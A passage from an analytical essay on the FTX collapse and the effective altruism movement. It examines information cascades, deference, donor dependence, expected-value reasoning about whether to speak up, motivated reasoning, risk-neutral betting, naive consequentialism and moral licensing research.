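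4. Dan realises that Carol would have deposited whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

Two of the first three people had evidence that the exchange was unsafe. If all three had shared their evidence, Carol would have seen two clues against the exchange and one in its favour, and kept her money. A thousand later deposits add no information, but a newcomer may mistake them for a thousand endorsements.

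With clues this accurate, a long queue settles on the right choice 81% of the time, barely better than the 75% that one person would manage alone. If on average one extra clue becomes public for every 1,000 people, the figure rises to 86%, and with ten it rises to 98%. The planning document of April 2018 could have been such a clue, but the people who wrote it kept it private.

Some of what happened around FTX looks like an information cascade. MacAskill took former employees' dealings with FTX as a sign that they no longer worried about Bankman-Fried. If they had stopped worrying partly because prominent investors and effective altruists trusted him, MacAskill was counting the same evidence twice.

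The model fits this case only partly. People in the model cannot talk to one another, whereas effective altruists talked constantly, even if they shared some of the most important things only in confidence. The former employee who conceded defeat was reacting mostly to FTX's apparent results and only partly, if at all, to other people's choices. The prospect of grants also gave people a reason to go along that had nothing to do with information.

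Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested in 1992 that a cascade can be distinguished from other kinds of conformity by how easily it breaks. Conformity driven by rewards or punishments gets sturdier as more people join, whereas a cascade stays fragile, and a small piece of public news can break it. The collapse of trust in FTX within days in November 2022 is only weak evidence of a cascade, because the news about Alameda's finances was not small and customers have good reason to flee an exchange once others start withdrawing, whatever they think of its honesty.

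### Deference to people who seemed to know more

The 1992 paper also considers what happens if the best-informed person goes first. Everyone else immediately copies that person, so nobody else's evidence affects what people choose. Everyone from the third person on would do better if the first were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second would then follow his own evidence, and his choice would give them more information.

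FTX's admirers included several people who could have seemed the best informed. MacAskill wrote that the backing of investors such as BlackRock and Sequoia suggested that the early critics had been mistaken, or that Bankman-Fried had changed. Before MacAskill began advising the Future Fund, he asked a successful cryptocurrency investor outside the movement for an opinion of Bankman-Fried. "He is a god," the investor replied. One commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* inferred from MacAskill's interviews that he had deferred to Beckstead, who has not said publicly what he checked.

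Others deferred to Bankman-Fried himself. He had proposed solving Twitter's content moderation problems with a blockchain, a shared public ledger of the kind cryptocurrencies run on. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, thought the idea daft but was reluctant to dismiss it because he thought Bankman-Fried knew much more about the technology. Wiblin still defends deferring to experts in this way, which is reasonable on a technical question, but it is less reasonable to judge whether a man is trustworthy by his expertise, frugal clothes or vegan diet. MacAskill later wrote of "a crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried, meaning that people who saw him as good in some ways assumed he was good in others.

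In February 2021 CEA said it had hired a third party to research everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. In April 2024 a commenter was still hoping to learn what checks CEA had made before accepting Bankman-Fried's gifts. Another commenter argued that a charity cannot rely on a standard outside check when people have brought significant and fairly reliable information directly to it. That seems right, because a firm hired to screen donors would have had little chance of finding complaints that people had made privately to the movement's leaders.

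### Forecasts before the collapse

A few effective altruists had put numbers on their doubts. Jonas V, the forum commenter who cut his estimate of customers' annual risk from 10% to 5%, had previously run the grantmaker EA Funds and the Center on Long-Term Risk. He remembered others who had put the risk at 10 to 15% a year until late 2021, but he knew of nobody who still believed that in late 2022. Some people with reservations had recommended keeping FTX's name off the Future Fund.

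Another commenter asked whether 10% was alarming for a two-year-old start-up. Jonas V replied that a 10% risk of the company failing would not be alarming, but that a similar risk of customers losing their money would be. A customer with a one-in-ten chance of losing everything each year needs to earn about 11% in the other years to break even.

He gave three reasons for becoming less worried: FTX had survived a crash in cryptocurrency prices, Sequoia had invested in it, and it had obtained an audit under standard US accounting rules. Surviving the crash was weaker evidence than it looked, because an exchange that secretly uses its customers' deposits can survive losses that would bankrupt an honest one. Sequoia's investment was someone else's choice, and people in a cascade copy others' choices. Only the audit checked FTX directly, but an audit of a company's accounts doesn't have to test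 its internal controls.

Jonas V later wrote that it had never occurred to him that FTX might not be keeping customers' money separate, because he did not know the financial regulations. In 2023 he came across an article from about 2018 on a broker that had mixed customers' funds with those of an affiliated trading firm. He thought that if he had read it in 2021, he would probably have suspected FTX of the same thing. He lost some of his savings in the bankruptcy.

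Public forecasters were even less worried. Metaculus' *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* (2021) attracted only 39 forecasters before it closed on 22 March 2022. MacAskill quoted their estimate as 1.3%, while the site lists a community prediction of 2%, with a range of 1% to 5%. Both figures were lower than the forecasts for two other exchanges, which were 5% in Metaculus' *Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* and 3% in Metaculus' *Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets*.

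A single collapse does not prove that 1.3% was a bad estimate, since unlikely things happen. Still, Jonas V had put the probability of the eventual outcome at 10%, nearly eight times as high, and even his later estimate of 5% was nearly four times as high.

It was also hard for pessimists to influence market prices. Ben West asked whether anyone had made money from predicting the collapse, and Jonas V did not think so. The best method was probably to bet against FTT, FTX's own token, on Binance, but that meant leaving money on another risky exchange. But he knew of people who had closely followed the news about the balance sheet and withdrawn everything a couple of days before the collapse.

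### The comparison with professional investors

It may seem unfair to blame philosophers and charity staff for missing a fraud that experts with large sums at stake also missed. In *If Professional Investors Missed This*, Kaufman (2022) wrote that the view that FTX had obviously been a fraud from the start was mostly wrong. A commenter on the November 2022 forum post *A personal statement on FTX* thought it very unfair to expect people who took the fund's money to outperform the market with far less information.

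Many professionals missed the fraud. According to the SEC's figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC says Bankman-Fried defrauded investors of $1.8 billion*, about 90 investors in the United States put in $1.1 billion of the $1.8 billion.

Carpenter (2022), in *Tech venture capital fueled FTX's rise*, accused FTX's investors of skipping basic checks. FTX had courted them with messy, incomplete spreadsheets, and once with a slide deck that executives had put together in a couple of hours. The investors did not insist on board seats, and the three-member board consisted of Bankman-Fried, a former FTX executive and a lawyer in Antigua who specialised in online gaming. Sequoia and Temasek, a Singaporean state investor, said that they had done extensive due diligence. Both sides could be partly right, since a determined liar can deceive even investors who check fairly carefully.

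Investors also had less reason than the charities to worry. Temasek lost $275 million, only 0.09% of its assets, according to *How VCs can avoid being tricked by obvious frauds*. Venture investors expect many of their bets to fail and make their money on the few that succeed, so one fraud does them limited harm. A charity that expected much of next year's budget from the Future Fund depended far more on FTX being sound. MacAskill now thinks nobody should rely on venture capitalists to detect fraud, because it is often not in their interest to do so.

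Not every professional trusted Bankman-Fried either. Carpenter repeats a Semafor source's claim that Andreessen Horowitz, a leading venture firm, declined to invest partly because its partners did not trust him. Dennis Kelleher, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for financial reform, said FTX executives could not answer his organisation's tough questions about their operations.

The comparison with investors is a good defence of ordinary grant recipients, who had no access to FTX's accounts and had mostly heard nothing about the 2018 departures from Alameda, but it is a weaker defence of the movement's leaders. Another commenter on *A personal statement on FTX* pointed out that MacAskill and the Future Fund's board had more direct information about Bankman-Fried's personality and about relationships within his group. Some of them had heard from people who had worked with him and left,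 so they did not need to be better than Sequoia at financial analysis. If Sequoia had never heard those complaints, its decision to invest was not evidence against them, and the Future Fund could have asked Sequoia whether it had talked to anyone who left Alameda in 2018.

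## Money, expected value and the cost of speaking up

By 2022, some of the people best placed to question Bankman-Fried had a strong reason to hope he was honest, because he was paying for part of their work and had promised to pay for far more. People who depend on a large donor may keep quiet to protect their jobs and projects, and even those who need nothing from the donor may do so if they calculate that silence does more good than a warning.

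### Gifts received and gifts promised

Bankman-Fried was an important donor before he had a company. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, lists him as having given it between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017. The post *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* calculates that he provided at least a tenth of the charity's income over its first six years, since it had raised only about £1 million by the end of 2016. The post has no figure for CEA, but it cites Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, according to which Bankman-Fried gave most of what he had earned in three years at Jane Street to three charities, including 80,000 Hours and CEA. MacAskill was CEA's chief executive from July 2016 to October 2017, so some of those gifts probably came in while he was in charge. According to the post, the charities did nothing wrong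 by taking the money, and its only criticism is that they have hardly mentioned it since.

The Future Fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months of 2022, TIME reported. About $33 million, roughly a fifth of the total, went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to CEA and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute. MacAskill personally received none of these grants, his advisory role at the fund was unpaid, and Longview mainly passes money on to others. But he sat on the board of EV, which housed CEA, while advising the fund that was paying CEA, so both roles gave him reason to hope that the donor was sound.

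These sums were small compared with what people expected. Bankman-Fried's fortune was once estimated at $26 billion, and he said he would give nearly all of it away. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in April 2022, he said he had given $50 million to $100 million so far and hoped to reach billions a year within five to ten years. He put the chance that he would eventually give less than $1 billion at under 10%, and the chance that he would give more than $50 billion at about half, though he admitted he was "sort of making it up". Those odds imply an expected total of at least $25 billion, about 150 times what the Future Fund paid out.

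### Dependence on the donor

Financial dependence on a donor can discourage criticism even if the donor threatens no one. The commenter huw, who had dismissed MacAskill's evidence about former staff who took grants, wrote under *Personal reflections on FTX* that "Everyone's salaries depended on them not knowing or disseminating this information". huw was not alleging a cover-up, and thought such things mostly happen subconsciously. In the same comment, huw pointed out that people who refused to deal with FTX suffered for it, personally and professionally, for two years.

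Not everyone needed FTX's grants. Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy had its own money, so that need cannot explain why he did not pursue the complaints he had heard. The explanation also fits the timing poorly, because the leaders who heard the first warnings in 2018 had no billions to protect, though they might have felt grateful for past gifts.

Financial dependence is a better explanation for silence in 2022, at least among organisations that were planning the next year's budget around the fund. It may also apply to 80,000 Hours, which presented Bankman-Fried that spring as a model of an ambitious career, although his known gifts to the charity were more than five years old by then. According to a forum comment quoted in the July 2024 post, some 80,000 Hours staff had worked at Alameda in its early days, had left, and thought he was a bad actor. It is unclear from the comment what they had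 told their managers.

A person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich, and described the motive as greed for access to money "with a philosopher twist". The twist is that an effective altruist can want the money entirely for other people, which makes the second route possible.

### When silence seems to do more good

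Suppose someone who cares only about doing the most good hears a serious accusation against a large donor. Let p be the chance that the donor is dishonest. A true warning would avert harm L with probability a, and a false warning would lose donations worth V with probability b.

Speaking up then averts, on average, p × a × L of harm, and costs (1 − p) × b × V in lost donations. The person should speak if

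p·a·L > (1 − p)·b·V

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p(aL + bV) > bV, so the threshold is

p > bV / (aL + bV)

As an invented but plausible example, suppose V is $1 billion and a and b are both 10%. If the only harm that counts is $100 million of damage to the movement, bV is $100 million and aL is $10 million. The threshold is then 100/110, or 91%, so the person should stay silent unless almost certain. If the $8 billion that customers stood to lose also counts, aL rises to $810 million and the threshold drops to 100/910, or 11%.

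In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, a listener who had heavily discounted the critics still put the chance of dishonesty at 25%. Someone with that estimate would speak up if they considered customers' losses, but would keep quiet if they considered only the movement's. An insular group might well overlook the customers, because its members meet the people who would lose grants but seldom meet those who would lose their savings.

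The threshold is just as sensitive to the other numbers:

| Assumption | L | V | a | b | Speak if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the movement's losses count | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% | 10% | 91% |
| Customers' losses count | $8 billion | $1 billion | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Customers count, but people rarely listen | $8 billion | $1 billion | 1% | 10% | 56% |
| Customers count, and the donor's promises are taken at face value | $8 billion | $25 billion | 10% | 10% | 76% |
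| Only the movement counts, but the warning is a quiet request for an audit | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% | 1% | 50% |

The third row shows that when earlier warnings have been ignored, the next person needs to be more certain of dishonesty before speaking up. The fourth row is more worrying, because promising $25 billion costs a donor nothing, yet anyone who believes the promise and does the sum needs to be 76% sure of dishonesty before speaking, even with every customer's loss included. A fraudster can therefore keep people quiet by promising money he will never have. The last row favours asking someone independent to look at the books, an option the movement's leaders seem to have overlooked in 2018. This is much less likely to drive away an honest donor than a public accusation is, so it takes less suspicion to justify.

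Nobody could have put L at $8 billion in 2018, before FTX opened. By 2022 FTX was holding billions in deposits, which anyone estimating L could have included. Customers have since recovered a good deal, as what remained of FTX agreed to pay victims $12.7 billion, according to Fortune (2024). With hindsight one might halve L, which would raise the second row's threshold from 11% to 20%, but a person deciding whether to speak in 2022 had no reason to count on a recovery.

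### What the sum leaves out

The formula treats a dishonest donor's gifts as worthless, so a true warning loses no V. Someone who considers only expected value would object that stolen money buys as many malaria nets as money earned honestly. If a true warning can also lose the donations, the cost of speaking is bV whether or not the donor is honest, and the threshold becomes bV/(aL). This is 12.5% if L includes customers' losses. If L includes only the movement's $100 million, the threshold is 1,000%, so that person would keep quiet even if certain of the fraud.

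One practical answer is that the people running a bankrupt company's estate can sometimes recover its donations for the creditors, even from charities that knew nothing of the fraud. MacAskill wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* that the collapse upset the plans of dozens of projects, which could not use money that FTX had given or promised them. With the damage to the movement's reputation included, $100 million looks too low an estimate of the movement's own losses. If those losses are $500 million, the original threshold for someone who cares only about the movement falls from 91% to 67%.

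Many people would refuse to do this calculation at all. On most ordinary views of morality, a charity with good reason to think its income is stolen should not spend it or lend the donor a good name, however good the cause, because doing so makes the charity complicit. Declining to praise a donor requires far less evidence than accusing him, but that option is missed when the choice is framed as public accusation or silence. On those views, a false accusation also wrongs an innocent person, which the formula ignores. That is a reason to speak carefully, and it again favours asking for a private check.

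The least reliable number in the calculation is probably p, because the person estimating it often has a stake in the answer. If someone whose honest estimate is 25% talks themselves down to 10%, silence becomes the better option in the second row.

### How a stake bends an estimate

Experiments suggest that people do this without noticing. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the documents from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist hit by a car had sued for $100,000. The students played plaintiff and defendant and bargained over a settlement for real money. If they could not agree, a judge's decision determined the amount. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what the judge would award and earned a bonus if the guess was close.

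Some students learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the case papers. In those pairs, the plaintiff's guess was on average about $18,600 higher than the defendant's, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When students learned their side only after reading, the average gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Everyone had the same papers and the same reason to guess accurately, so the larger gap must have come from how students read the evidence once they knew which conclusion they wanted.

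An adviser who is already hoping for a grant when an accusation arrives resembles the students who knew their side first. But the students were playing for a few dollars, their roles lasted about an hour, and none of them had a moral mission or an old friend at stake. Those differences might well make the bias larger outside the laboratory, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), a later experiment with the same lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked the students in some pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who weren't asked to do this. A grantee could similarly write down the best reasons for distrusting a donor before deciding whether to trust him.

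### Bankman-Fried's bets

The size of V also depends on whether a donor's twentieth billion does as much good as the first. Bankman-Fried thought it nearly did. A person who spends money on himself soon runs out of things worth buying, but Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that "more good is more good" and that the world could absorb at least $100 billion before good uses began to run out. He completely agreed when his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

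He said he had founded FTX on this reasoning. He was more optimistic about the idea than anyone else at Alameda, but even he gave it only a 20% chance of any success. The biggest exchanges were making a few billion dollars a year, so after dividing by five to reflect those odds and discounting further, he still thought the attempt might be worth about $1 billion.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of the world, which means caring about the expected value and not about how widely the outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should. Cowen then described a hypothetical game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked if he would keep playing,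 double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted the bet on the condition that the second Earth would be out of reach of the first, since otherwise people might have settled it anyway.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51 multiplied by itself ten times, about 1 in 840. The average stays above one only because there are 1,024 Earths in that case. The expected value rises with every further round while the chance of survival shrinks towards zero, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would gamble the world into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that he would not necessarily do so, since he might gamble it into "an enormously valuable existence".

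People accept odd conclusions in thought experiments that they would never act on, so this exchange is poor evidence that Bankman-Fried would take customers' deposits. But he seems to have had a similar attitude to real risks. The forecaster Nate Silver told Fortune that Bankman-Fried had called people wimps if they wouldn't risk ruining their lives. Silver also thought Bankman-Fried could not recognise that Bitcoin might fall. If Silver is right, Bankman-Fried's problem was partly that he misjudged probabilities, which no rule for combining them could correct.

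Risk-neutral giving also affects which donors a movement ends up with. Bankman-Fried told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among "the most and maybe least successful". If 1,024 altruists each stake $1 million on ten fair double-or-nothing bets, on average one finishes with just over $1 billion and the other 1,023 with nothing. The movement has no more money than before, but nearly all its grants now come from one person, who has won every bet and whose luck is easy to mistake for genius.

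In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) took back part of what he had written to promote the interview. His summary had said that a donor offered either $1 billion for certain or a 10% chance of $15 billion should take the gamble, because its expected value is $1.5 billion. He had called this approach "totally rational", but now considered that somewhere between an oversimplification and an error. A fund of $15 billion would multiply the money in Bankman-Fried's favourite fields by two to five, and the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first, so Wiblin leaned towards the certain $1 billion. He would take the gamble if the amounts were in millions, because $15 million would hardly change the size of the field.

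The choice is close, and in a simple logarithmic model it depends on how much money the field already has. If every doubling of a field's funding adds the same amount of good, the gamble is about 7% better than the certain gift for a field with $15 billion, but the certain gift is about 32% better for a field with $5 billion. Misha, a commenter on Wiblin's post, thought the gamble was probably right, because it would be wrong only if the extra $15 billion cut the value of the last dollar to about a third.

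The same model reduces the value of a donor's promises. In the field with $15 billion, a gift of $25 billion is worth only about 15 times as much as a gift of $1 billion. Using that ratio in the fourth row of the table lowers the threshold from 76% to about 65%, which is still high.

Wiblin also argued that losing everything can leave a donor's causes worse off than if he had never given, because people have built careers and organisations around the money and their work stops half-finished. He added that donors' fortunes tend to fall together in a recession, so a donor who loses a bet cannot assume that others will fill the gap. He also wrote that if FTX had gambled with other people's money, it had done more than lose a coin toss.

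### Naive and sophisticated consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures consequences by well-being. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. A naive consequentialist calculates the consequences of each act and breaks a rule whenever the calculation favours it. A sophisticated consequentialist has the same goal but distrusts such calculations and knows that other people rely on the rules, and so tells the truth even when a particular lie looks beneficial.

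A donor might think a lie has a 95% chance of raising $10 million for good causes and a 5% chance of being exposed and doing $100 million of damage. The expected gain is $9.5 million − $5 million, or $4.5 million, so a naive consequentialist would lie. But if the real chance of exposure is 15%, the lie has an expected loss of $6.5 million. Even if 5% is correct, someone who lies whenever the expected value is positive will lie many times. After 20 such lies, there is a 64% chance that at least one has been exposed, and people may then trust that person too little for more lies to work.

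One early Alameda employee accused Bankman-Fried of reasoning in the naive way from the beginning. The employee told the New Yorker, in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, that Bankman-Fried was excited about listing derivatives on FTX that would lose money for most customers who held them for long. The employee thought the plan was to "scam people out of their money and then give it to charity". Bankman-Fried's spokesperson declined to comment. The employee had fallen out with Bankman-Fried and gave this account after the collapse.

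MacAskill rejected this kind of reasoning within days of the bankruptcy. He wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means, and that people who think they are the exception are fooling themselves. He pointed to warnings that he and others in the movement had published before the bankruptcy, in his own book *What We Owe the Future*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, an essay by Karnofsky on the perils of maximising, and CEA's guiding principles.

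In 2024 he argued that even a strict utilitarian should take common-sense rules seriously and be very suspicious of reasoning that departs wildly from them, because integrity and cooperation have good consequences. He also argued that nobody should be confident that utilitarianism is true, so a reasonable person also gives weight to moral views that forbid some acts outright. He admitted that when people confused effective altruism with naive utilitarianism, he used to see it as their mistake and treat his answer as an afterthought.

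The New Yorker described the balance between pursuing the greatest good and deferring to common sense as unstable. Effective altruists who always pursue the greatest good may become ruthless, while those who defer to common sense have little to set them apart. A sophisticated consequentialist could reply that people can choose unusual causes and still keep ordinary promises, as most effective altruists seem to do.

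His arguments are more convincing against fraud than against silence. Common sense clearly forbids theft and lying, but it is much vaguer about when someone must pass on a complaint about a friend. An effective altruist could sincerely reject naive reasoning, never lie, and still decide whether to speak up by weighing the donations that might be lost. A sophisticated consequentialist would want a rule for this too, such as always sending credible allegations to someone with no stake in the donor's money.

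### Whether anyone made the calculation

Critics infer from the incentives and the movement's habits of thought that its leaders kept quiet about Bankman-Fried because they judged his donations to be worth more than a warning. No published document shows a leader making that decision. TIME wrote only that the warnings "may have presented" a choice between a big donor of doubtful ethics and millions of dollars for the cause. The New Yorker wrote of "every incentive to look the other way", but added that the leaders had behaved more or less normally.

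There is better evidence that the size of a possible gift affected whom MacAskill cultivated. He wrote that he had been in touch with Elon Musk in 2022 because Musk had pledged at least half his wealth, which would come to over $100 billion, and it mattered enormously to the world whether that money was used well. This is openly stated expected-value reasoning about a donor, but any fundraiser might say the same, and it does not involve hiding anything.

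Some people still criticised the role of money in the movement. Early in 2022 Josh Morrison, who runs an organisation that promotes vaccine trials, warned on the effective altruism forum about the movement's growing "Ponzi-ishness" and said that admirable people may deceive others when it is in their interest. Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, had already criticised the movement's reliance on a few large donors. Both were criticising a system, which is easier than accusing the man who funds it.

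MacAskill's conduct counts against the idea that he deliberately weighed the money against the risk of fraud. Someone who thought there was an even chance that Bankman-Fried was a crook might have kept quiet for the money, but would have been foolish to advise his fund and praise him on podcasts, because exposure would then do the movement far more damage. MacAskill's enthusiasm makes more sense if he thought the risk was low. The prospect of billions may have helped persuade him that it was, just as knowing which side they were on helped lead the students to misjudge the lawsuit. Letters and notes from late 2021, when Beckstead and MacAskill were deciding whether to work with the FTX Foundation, might show how they weighed the old complaints, but neither man has published any.

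## Moral mission and trust in fellow members

The prospect of billions gave MacAskill one reason to think well of Bankman-Fried, and their shared membership in effective altruism gave him another. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, he admitted that he had been too quick to assume that anyone who seemed to be "part of the EA team" was trustworthy and honest. Early Alameda staff made the same assumption about one another, and it worked very well for a few months.

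### Trust in place of controls

An early employee told the New Yorker, in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, that everyone at Alameda believed they were "all on the same team", making money to improve the world rather than for themselves. The employee had never seen anything like it in a whole career at start-ups. Such trust saves money because colleagues who share a goal can skip much of the supervision and paperwork. Ben West writes in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* that he left a company he had founded and started work at Alameda before anyone had put his shares in writing.

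Whether a firm can reasonably skip its financial controls depends on how much money it holds. Suppose an accountant who costs $100,000 a year would prevent any theft, and that without one there is a 1% chance each year that a dishonest colleague takes everything. A firm with $2 million then expects to lose $20,000 a year, much less than the accountant's salary. A firm with $100 million expects to lose $1 million, ten times the salary. Even if its staff trust one another enough to put the risk at 0.2%, the expected loss is $200,000, still twice the salary. Alameda went from a few million dollars to more than $100 million within months of its launch, according to Fox Business, so working without controls was sensible in its first weeks but soon became too risky.

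Shared values also don't prevent honest mistakes, which make up much of what accountants catch. According to a forum summary of Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, when Alameda lost track of its XRP, Bankman-Fried thought there was about an 80% chance that the coins would turn up, so he suggested counting them at 80% of their value. On a loss of $4 million, that leaves $3.2 million on the books. A trader might reasonably use this figure to estimate what he will recover, but a lender who saw it in the accounts would not learn that the coins were missing.

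Bankman-Fried had seen better practice at Jane Street, which has extensive risk controls. Bouscal told the Journal that Bankman-Fried didn't want to feel constrained, and that as a result the staff "ended up not really knowing how much money we even had".

Trust probably also made people slower to see a pattern in his behavior. One of the managers who resigned described the reasons as "one hundred small things", according to *affected altruism*, a review of Lewis's book. If each small thing is only 5% more likely under a dishonest boss than under an honest but chaotic one, a single incident is almost no evidence of dishonesty. A hundred independent incidents would multiply the odds of dishonesty by about 130. Real incidents are not independent, since one careless habit can produce dozens of them, so the true figure would be much lower. But colleagues who forgive each incident separately because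 the boss shares their goals never consider the incidents together.

The early employee said, in game theory terms, that everyone played "cooperate" for months and then Bankman-Fried "defected and destroyed the commons". In such games, a group does best if everyone cooperates, but each member can gain by cheating the others, so most groups watch for cheats. A group whose members are sure that nobody would cheat saves the effort of watching, but it also has the most to lose if they are wrong about one person.

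### The Corolla and the penthouse

By 2022 Bankman-Fried was known for driving a Toyota Corolla, sleeping on a beanbag and living with roommates. Wiblin mentioned the beanbag and the roommates when introducing him on the 80,000 Hours podcast. MacAskill cited these details to the New Yorker's reporter as evidence of his commitment, and wrote in a post about honest signals that Bankman-Fried's veganism and Corolla were "awesome, and totally the right call". People outside the movement liked these details too. A business podcast, Pushkin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants to Save the World*, opened with the roommates and the Corolla.

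The story left out that the roommates lived in a penthouse in a gated community in the Bahamas. The New Yorker put its price at $40 million, while MacAskill put it at $30 million. Bankman-Fried also had use of a private jet.

Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried's Corolla was part of a media strategy, and that he began driving it only after returning a more luxurious company car, CNN (2023) reported. She also said he considered his untidy hair "very valuable" and believed it had earned him bigger bonuses at Jane Street. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to make him look calculating. Bankman-Fried told the court that he had been "too busy and lazy" to get a haircut and wore shorts because they were comfortable, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried Continues Testimony*.

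People who repeated the story of Bankman-Fried's frugality knew different amounts about how he lived. Wiblin later said he had known nothing of the high life in the Bahamas, though he did have one clue. When he asked Bankman-Fried on the podcast whether any expensive things tempted him, Bankman-Fried replied, "I kind of like nice apartments". A senior member of the movement told the New Yorker that he had known about both the couch-sleeping and the "nice stuff", but had repeated only the frugal half "because it was just a thing you said". He considered the result "adjacent to a lie" but did not blame individuals for it.

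MacAskill visited the complex, so he knew about the penthouse at some point, but he hasn't said when. When the New Yorker questioned him in 2022, he replied that he had given his honest impression, and that Bankman-Fried did not live particularly extravagantly for someone so rich. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, he wrote that, as far as he could see, Bankman-Fried usually cooked his own dinner, dressed shabbily and never took a holiday. He had asked Singh about the luxury and heard that suitable housing was scarce, and that FTX needed somewhere secure and attractive enough to persuade staff to move from the United States. He added that ten people shared the penthouse, and that a tenth of its $30 million price was about 0.01% of Bankman-Fried's wealth. After the collapse MacAskill listened to the podcast again, noticed the remark about nice apartments, and concluded that there had been more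 self-interest than Singh had suggested.

His arithmetic is roughly right. A man with $20 billion who gives away 99% still has $200 million to live on, so a $3 million share of a penthouse doesn't contradict the pledge. But by the same arithmetic, the Corolla is worthless as evidence of commitment. If a luxury car costs $80,000 more, the difference is the same share of his wealth as 20 cents is for someone with $50,000. MacAskill had argued on the forum that a sign of commitment must involve some sacrifice to mean anything. Ellison had taken the other side that spring, arguing that effective altruists no longer needed frugality because they could show commitment with less sacrifice.

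Even if the story of Bankman-Fried's frugality had been completely true, it would have been poor evidence of his honesty. Wiblin had told him that he did not doubt his promise to give, because fast cars and a yacht would do nothing for him. That was a fair reason to think Bankman-Fried would not spend the money on himself, but little reason to think he would get it honestly, because someone who steals for charity may not want luxuries either. A commenter on MacAskill's post similarly complained that journalists' interest in luxury teaches people the wrong lesson about a fraud that several seemingly well-meaning people committed together.

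### Good deeds as an excuse

Moral licensing is the idea that past good conduct makes later bad conduct easier to excuse, in oneself or in others. Psychologists describe two versions. With moral credit, people accept that an act is wrong but feel that earlier good deeds offset it. With moral credentials, the good deeds change how people interpret the act, so that sloppy accounts at a philanthropist's firm seem innocent when they would seem sinister at a stranger's.

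*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports the original experiments on moral credentials. In one of them, students first chose someone for an ordinary job. For some students, the best applicant on the list was a woman or a black man. The students then judged who would suit a job that people associate with white men. Those who had been able to choose the woman or the black man were more willing to favour a white man for this second job. The effect was similar in a further experiment where the audience did not know about the earlier choice, which suggests that people were partly reassuring themselves.

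In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked 46 students to write a short story about themselves and then offered them the chance to give to charity. Students gave an average of $1.07 if they had to use flattering words, $2.71 if the words were neutral, and $5.30 if they were unflattering. The differences were large, but the sample was very small. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the work with 105, 150 and 940 people in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) and found no moral licensing effect in any sample.

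Blanken and two of the same colleagues then pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015). They found an average effect of d = 0.31, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. This means the average person who has just done something good behaves worse than about 62% of people who have not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But studies with positive results are more likely to be published, which inflates such averages. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this with two methods in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* and got effects of 0.18 and −0.05, the second of which is effectively zero.

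A newer analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), may explain why the results vary so much. Rotella, Jung and colleagues pooled more than 100 experiments and found an effect size of about 0.6 when someone had watched the participants do the good deed, but little more than 0.1 when nobody had. If they are right, licensing is mostly about reputation, as people take more liberties once others have seen them behave well. This may be relevant to Bankman-Fried, whose giving was very public.

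None of this explains much about why Bankman-Fried took customers' money. The experiments deal with small lapses, such as a stingy donation, not theft on this scale. If he believed the money would do more good in his hands, he would not have thought he was doing wrong, so he needed no licence. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, accuses him of using the movement to justify a fraudulent business. Such laundering is deliberate, whereas licensing requires no plan. Ellison's testimony about the Corolla fits laundering better. Scharpf's article is an opinion piece and contains no evidence about what Bankman-Fried was thinking.

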